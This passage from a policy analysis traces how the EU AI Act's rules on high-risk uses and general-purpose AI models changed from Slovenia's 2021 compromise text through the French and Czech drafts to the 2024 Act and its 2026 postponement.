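Annex III of the Commission's draft included "crime analytics", meaning systems that let the police search large, unrelated data sets for unknown patterns or hidden relationships. Slovenia removed the entry without giving a reason in its cover note or progress report. Statewatch and EDRi drew attention to the removal. Malgieri and Tiani warned that, without the high-risk safeguards, such systems could produce false correlations and lead to unnecessary arrests.

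The removal was narrower than it sounds, because systems that predict offences by profiling people, or profile them during an investigation, stayed on the list. A program that searches phone records, number plates and bank transfers for unknown connections would have come off the list until the police used it to profile someone. But a false connection at that stage can bring an innocent person under suspicion, so Malgieri and Tiani had good reason to worry.

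Slovenia's smaller changes narrowed some entries and widened others. It narrowed the entry on police tools for detecting deepfakes, and Kazim and colleagues observed that the entry on courts no longer covered research, although research tools can influence how judges read case law. It widened the entries on policing and migration to include systems that others run on behalf of the authorities.

The main addition for private business was an entry on insurance, which covered setting premiums, underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) and assessing claims. The presidency explained in Recital 37 that badly designed systems could cause financial exclusion and discrimination. Small providers of credit scoring kept their exemption for systems they run themselves, but the insurance entry had no equivalent, so a small mutual insurer would have had to meet all the requirements. Kazim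 and colleagues agreed that insurance belonged on the list but wondered whether lawmakers would now have to name every risky application one by one.

EDRi complained that the Annex III list would be reviewed every two years instead of every year, a change the presidency had presented only as a new reporting duty. Slovenia also put a five-year limit on the Commission's power to add entries, though the power would renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objected. New entries still had to fit one of the annex's eight areas. To make room for pollution control, Slovenia had to rewrite one area's heading, which the Commission could not have done on its own.

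### The joint statement of 30 November 2021

On the day the presidency presented its text to the working party, a large group of organisations published *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), drafted by EDRi, Access Now, the Panoptykon Foundation and seven others. The statement discusses only the Commission's proposal and was not a reply to Slovenia. An earlier draft sent to possible signatories already contained the same demands on social scoring.

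Counts of the signatories range from 114 to 124. The statement's text gives 114, and Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* gives 115. But the numbered list at the end of the statement has 120 names, and EDRi announced the statement on behalf of itself and 119 others the day it was published, so 120 is the best figure for that date. Some groups evidently joined later, as the list on EDRi's website has 124 names. EDRi's 2022 review gives 123.

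Several of the demands match what Slovenia did. The signatories wanted the scoring ban to cover private actors and to drop the word "trustworthiness", insurance to be added to the high-risk list, and people to be protected against exploitation of their "social or economic status". The earlier draft did not include that last demand, and a reviewer for the Belgian Disability Forum had objected in the margin that a partial list made some groups seem more legitimate than others. The statement came too late to have influenced the Slovenian text. EDRi may have influenced it earlier, since it had answered the Commission's consultation in August, but the match alone does not prove this.

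The signatories also asked for many measures that Slovenia did not include. They wanted to ban emotion recognition, AI that predicts crime, and all remote biometric identification, whether done live or afterwards and no matter who used it. Organisations that use high-risk AI would have to assess its impact on fundamental rights before deploying it. People affected by a system would have a right to an explanation and a remedy, and public interest groups could complain on their behalf.

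Malgieri and Tiani also considered the lack of individual rights and remedies a persistent problem. They added that emotion recognition was not even classed as high-risk and carried only a duty to inform people. That was true when a shop or an advertiser used it, but Annex III listed its use by police and border authorities as high-risk.

### What became law

The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. The final Act covers social scoring by private bodies, as Slovenia had proposed, and keeps both conditions and the wording about a period of time. Recital 31 still protects lawful evaluation for a specific purpose. The Commission issued non-binding guidelines two days after the bans took effect. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

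The guidelines support the reading of Recital 17 that a specific purpose is not enough by itself. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines allow credit scoring, insurance risk scoring and fraud detection if they serve clearly defined purposes and comply with EU or national law. A bank may score borrowers on relevant financial data, but may not use data from unrelated social contexts or treat people disproportionately.

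The guidelines partly address EDRi's concern about welfare. They treat scoring by welfare agencies as illegal if it uses unrelated personal data such as origin and race, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*. An agency that selects claimants using only its benefit records can probably still rely on the permission for fraud detection.

Slovenia's other changes had mixed fortunes:

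| Subject | Slovenian text (2021) | Final Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that justify live biometric identification | Threats to life, safety, health or critical infrastructure, and terrorist attacks | Threats to life or safety, and terrorist attacks |
| Offences that justify it | Listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years | A shorter list, with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
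| Crime analytics | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| Insurance | High-risk for all types | High-risk for life and health insurance only |
| Pollution control | High-risk | Not on the list |
| Review of the high-risk list | Every two years | Every year |
| Highest fine for a banned practice | €30 million or 6% of turnover | €35 million or 7% of turnover |

The final Act also keeps the national security exclusion and still does not define "national security". Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines do define it. The final wording is more careful than Slovenia's in one respect, because Recital 24 makes clear that a system built for national security comes under the Act when someone uses it for law enforcement. A police force that takes over an intelligence service's software can therefore no longer claim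 the exemption.

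## What member states and the final law did with the exemption

Slovenia circulated Article 52a on 29 November 2021, and France deleted it from the draft less than six months later, on 13 May 2022. Governments had several chances to comment in between, but little of what they said is public.

### What governments said

On 3 December 2021 the presidency asked for written comments on Articles 30 to 85, which include Article 52a, according to the Austrian Parliament's register. The working party discussed the Slovenian text on 11 January 2022, after France had taken over the presidency. Two days later, France told the Council of the European Union that the discussion had been detailed, but did not record any government's view.

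Most governments sent their comments at the end of January. The Council of the EU's *Consolidated table of comments* (2022), dated 11 February, covers 21 member states, all except Cyprus, France, Germany, Greece, Luxembourg and Romania. Inclusion in the table shows only that a government commented on something in Articles 30 to 85. On 24 March France asked for another round of comments on Articles 40 to 55a, according to its progress report to the Council. The Future of Life Institute wrote in May that many member states had commented on Article 52a, but did not name them.

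The most informative record concerns the French replacement for Article 52a and comes from a meeting on 17 May 2022. According to the minutes, which Schyns obtained, some states welcomed duties for general-purpose systems, while others said such systems should "not be covered by the regulation". Schyns does not name the countries. Slovenia's approach evidently still had supporters after France dropped it, but it is unclear from the minutes how many there were, or whether any of them had asked for the exemption in 2021.

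### France's replacement

The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) put three new articles, 4a to 4c, in place of Article 52a. It defined a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends "to perform generally applicable functions" and that people may use in many contexts. The list of functions was almost the same as Slovenia's, so the definition was hardly tighter. The consequences were very different. A developer whose system "may be used" for a high-risk purpose, or as part of a high-risk system, would have had to:

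- manage the system's risks;
- meet the standards for training data;
- draw up technical documentation and keep it for ten years;
- supply instructions for use;
- make the system accurate, robust and secure;
- give downstream companies the information they needed to comply, with protection for trade secrets.

The developer would have assessed its own compliance and monitored the system after release. France left out the requirements to build in logging and human oversight. To address the objection that a system without a purpose cannot meet requirements that depend on one, France would have had the developer read mentions of the intended purpose in those requirements as "possible use" in a high-risk system. The developer would then know which uses to consider, but a language model has possible uses in most areas of Annex III, and setting one accuracy threshold that suits them all would still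 be hard.

Article 4a kept general-purpose systems subject to the bans in Article 5 and the disclosure duties in Article 52. The maker of a general chatbot could therefore no longer argue, as it might have under the Slovenian text, that it didn't have to tell people they were talking to a machine.

The new duties did not apply to small and medium-sized developers, so a start-up that built its CV-ranking tool on a small developer's model would have been no better off than under Article 52a. Any developer could also avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided that it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. A large company that knew recruiters were using its model would have found it hard to rely on this exemption, though a court might have taken years to decide whether it could.

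France told the Council of the European Union that it wanted a fair distribution of responsibilities and a level playing field. Its report, dated 16 May, did not list general-purpose AI among the open issues, but participants at the next day's meeting were divided on it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was pleased with France, and Jones (2022) announced in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* that the country had backed a "major FLI position". However, the institute had wanted an outside body to assess these systems, while France let developers assess their own.

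The Commission had also changed its position, according to Schyns. It had first seen no need to define general-purpose systems, but now supported both defining them and including them in the law. Schyns does not report why, but one reason may be that the term needed a definition once duties depended on it.

### The Czech postponement

Czechia took over the presidency in July 2022 and did not at first treat general-purpose AI as a main issue. The Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) gave governments options on the definition of AI, the high-risk list, enforcement and national security, but none on general-purpose systems, which they had disagreed about in May.

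In September, the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022) proposed that the selected high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to general-purpose systems. The Commission would first have to study the likely effects and then adopt an implementing act, a detailed set of rules made under an existing law, to specify how the requirements should apply. Czechia wanted the rules to suit these systems and to take account of technical feasibility and the market. The Commission could also set out how developers must cooperate with downstream companies. Belgium's written comments on these articles are among the few documents that link a named government to this part of the draft.

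The French text might have let a large company avoid the duties by working through a small partner firm. Czechia closed that loophole but kept the exemption for developers that excluded high-risk uses in their instructions.

Governments settled the text on 18 November, when Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that they had agreed to leave the details to the Commission. Ministers approved it as the general approach on 6 December. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) confirms that "certain requirements for high-risk AI systems" would apply once the Commission had adapted them.

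Critics on both sides disliked this. Schyns wrote that the Council had decided to "kick the can down the road" by at least a year and a half. Bitkom (2022), which represents Germany's digital industry, objected to moving such a central question from the legislative process to the EU's administration. Bitkom had the stronger point, because Parliament does not vote on implementing acts. Czechia did have a reasonable answer to Google and Microsoft's complaint that the high-risk requirements did not fit their systems. But developers would not have known their duties, or start-ups what help to expect, until the Commission had finished its work.

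### ChatGPT, the experts and Parliament

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, between the governments' agreement and the ministers' vote. The launch therefore did not influence the Council's position, although Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) dates that position to "just after the launch". It had a large effect in Parliament, which was still working on its own version. The launch put general-purpose AI "squarely on the political agenda", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's later *Coded for Privileged Access*.

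Schyns reports that in 2022 the Greens and the Left in the European Parliament wanted every system with undetermined uses to count as high-risk, while the liberal group Renew would have held developers only to the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The conservative ECR group proposed that general-purpose systems should not "by themselves only" come under the law, using the wording of Article 52a, which France had already deleted from the Council's draft.

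In April 2023 researchers led by the AI Now Institute, a US research body that studies the social effects of AI, published a brief against exempting developers, with more than 50 signatories. They argued that downstream companies cannot effectively reduce the risks a model brings into their products, and that the model's developer must be responsible for the data and design it chose. They also warned against letting developers avoid responsibility through a standard legal disclaimer. That objection applies to the French and Czech texts as well as Slovenia's, because both exempted a developer that excluded high-risk uses. The researchers liked the Council's broad definition and did not want lawmakers to narrow the rules to chatbots.

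Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023). They would have required developers of "foundation models", the large models on which others build, to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data and document their models, whether or not anyone used the models for a high-risk purpose. France and Czechia, by contrast, had made a developer's duties depend on whether a model had possible high-risk uses.

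By the autumn of 2023, France had changed its position and joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models. The three countries preferred codes of conduct. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* describes an October meeting between their officials and technology companies, after which the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". The Council of the EU listed foundation models among the twelve topics for its last round of talks with Parliament in December, and the two sides reached a deal that month.

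### What the 2024 Act requires

The final Act distinguishes between a general-purpose AI model, such as GPT-4, and a system built on it, such as ChatGPT. A model does not have to meet the high-risk requirements, regardless of how people might use it, but its developer has separate duties under Articles 53 and 55.

Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document how it trained and tested the model and give the authorities that documentation on request. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. It must also give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems.

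Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole, must also test those models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. A developer can contest this, and the Commission can classify models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

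For the start-up with the CV tool, the most useful part is the information that the developer must provide. It covers what the model can and cannot do, the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected them. Edwards had doubted that downstream companies would get such information by contract, but the law now entitles them to it. They still have no right to inspect the data or to have the developer change the model.

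Developers of open-source models do not have to supply this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft from the final talks, already contained a similar exception. A start-up can examine such a model's code and parameters, but it cannot learn from them what data the model was trained on.

In the other case, an employer puts CVs straight into a chatbot. Under Article 25 the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, much as it would have under Article 52a. The chatbot's maker must help the employer comply unless the maker has clearly stated that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. The final law therefore keeps the disclaimer to which the AI Now Institute objected, though the disclaimer does not release a developer from its duties for the underlying model.

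| Text | Duties of the developer | Duties of a company that builds a high-risk product on the system | What the developer owes that company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No special duties; high-risk duties only if it intends a high-risk use | All high-risk duties | Cooperation, in a recital only |
| Slovenia, November 2021 | None for the general-purpose system itself | All high-risk duties | Cooperation, in a recital only |
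| France, May 2022 | Most high-risk requirements if a high-risk use is possible | All high-risk duties | Information needed to comply |
| Czechia, December 2022 | High-risk requirements, after the Commission adapts them | All high-risk duties | Information needed to comply, with details from the Commission |
| Final law, 2024 | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary; testing, risk reduction and incident reports for systemic risk | All high-risk duties | Documentation of the model |

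The third column is the same throughout. For all the argument about Article 52a, no draft relieved the downstream company of anything.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

The duties for model developers took effect on 2 August 2025, although the 2024 Act gave developers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to fix or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so the Commission can use these powers against US companies. Article 52a would not have given any authority these powers over the developer of a general-purpose system.

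The high-risk duties, by contrast, have been postponed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties were due to start. It is dated 8 July and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July, although the European Parliament's research service gives 29 May as its adoption date. For the uses listed in Annex III, it moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. That later date applies to the start-up's tool, because the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The dates for general-purpose models did not change, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

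Lawmakers justified the delay on the grounds that the technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that are to supervise and assess high-risk systems. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), they had published only one by October 2026, on quality management. The duties for models took effect without any standards. The Commission has not requested any and refers developers to a code of practice. Unlike following a standard, following the code gives developers no legal presumption that they comply.

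The same amendments also extended the supervision of model developers. Where one company or group makes both a model and a system based on it, the Commission's AI Office will, with some exceptions, supervise both. The AI Office will therefore supervise a model developer that sells its own CV-ranking tool, while a national authority will supervise the start-up.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse. The ban applies even to a general image generator whose provider never intended such use, if the result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. In 2023, Muller wanted a test of foreseeable use for general-purpose systems, and the EU now has something close to it for these images.

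The order of events is a problem for the approach behind Article 52a, which relied on the high-risk rules to deal with any harm from general-purpose systems. If the article had become law and the same delay had followed, neither the developer nor the start-up would have had any high-risk duties for the CV tool before December 2027, six years after Slovenia wrote the article. The delay would probably still have happened, because its causes, missing standards and late authorities, have little to do with general-purpose AI. Data protection law, discrimination law and the bans in Article 5 would still have applied, but none of these requires a company to test a hiring tool before selling it in the way the high-risk rules do.

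The actual law has only partly filled this gap. The developer must now document its model, but the AI Act does not yet require anyone to check how the finished tool ranks applicants, and the model's documentation cannot show that. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay has not made the start-up's eventual task much easier either. She considers the high-risk requirements excessive and the amendments largely cosmetic, and concludes that the EU has only gained time.
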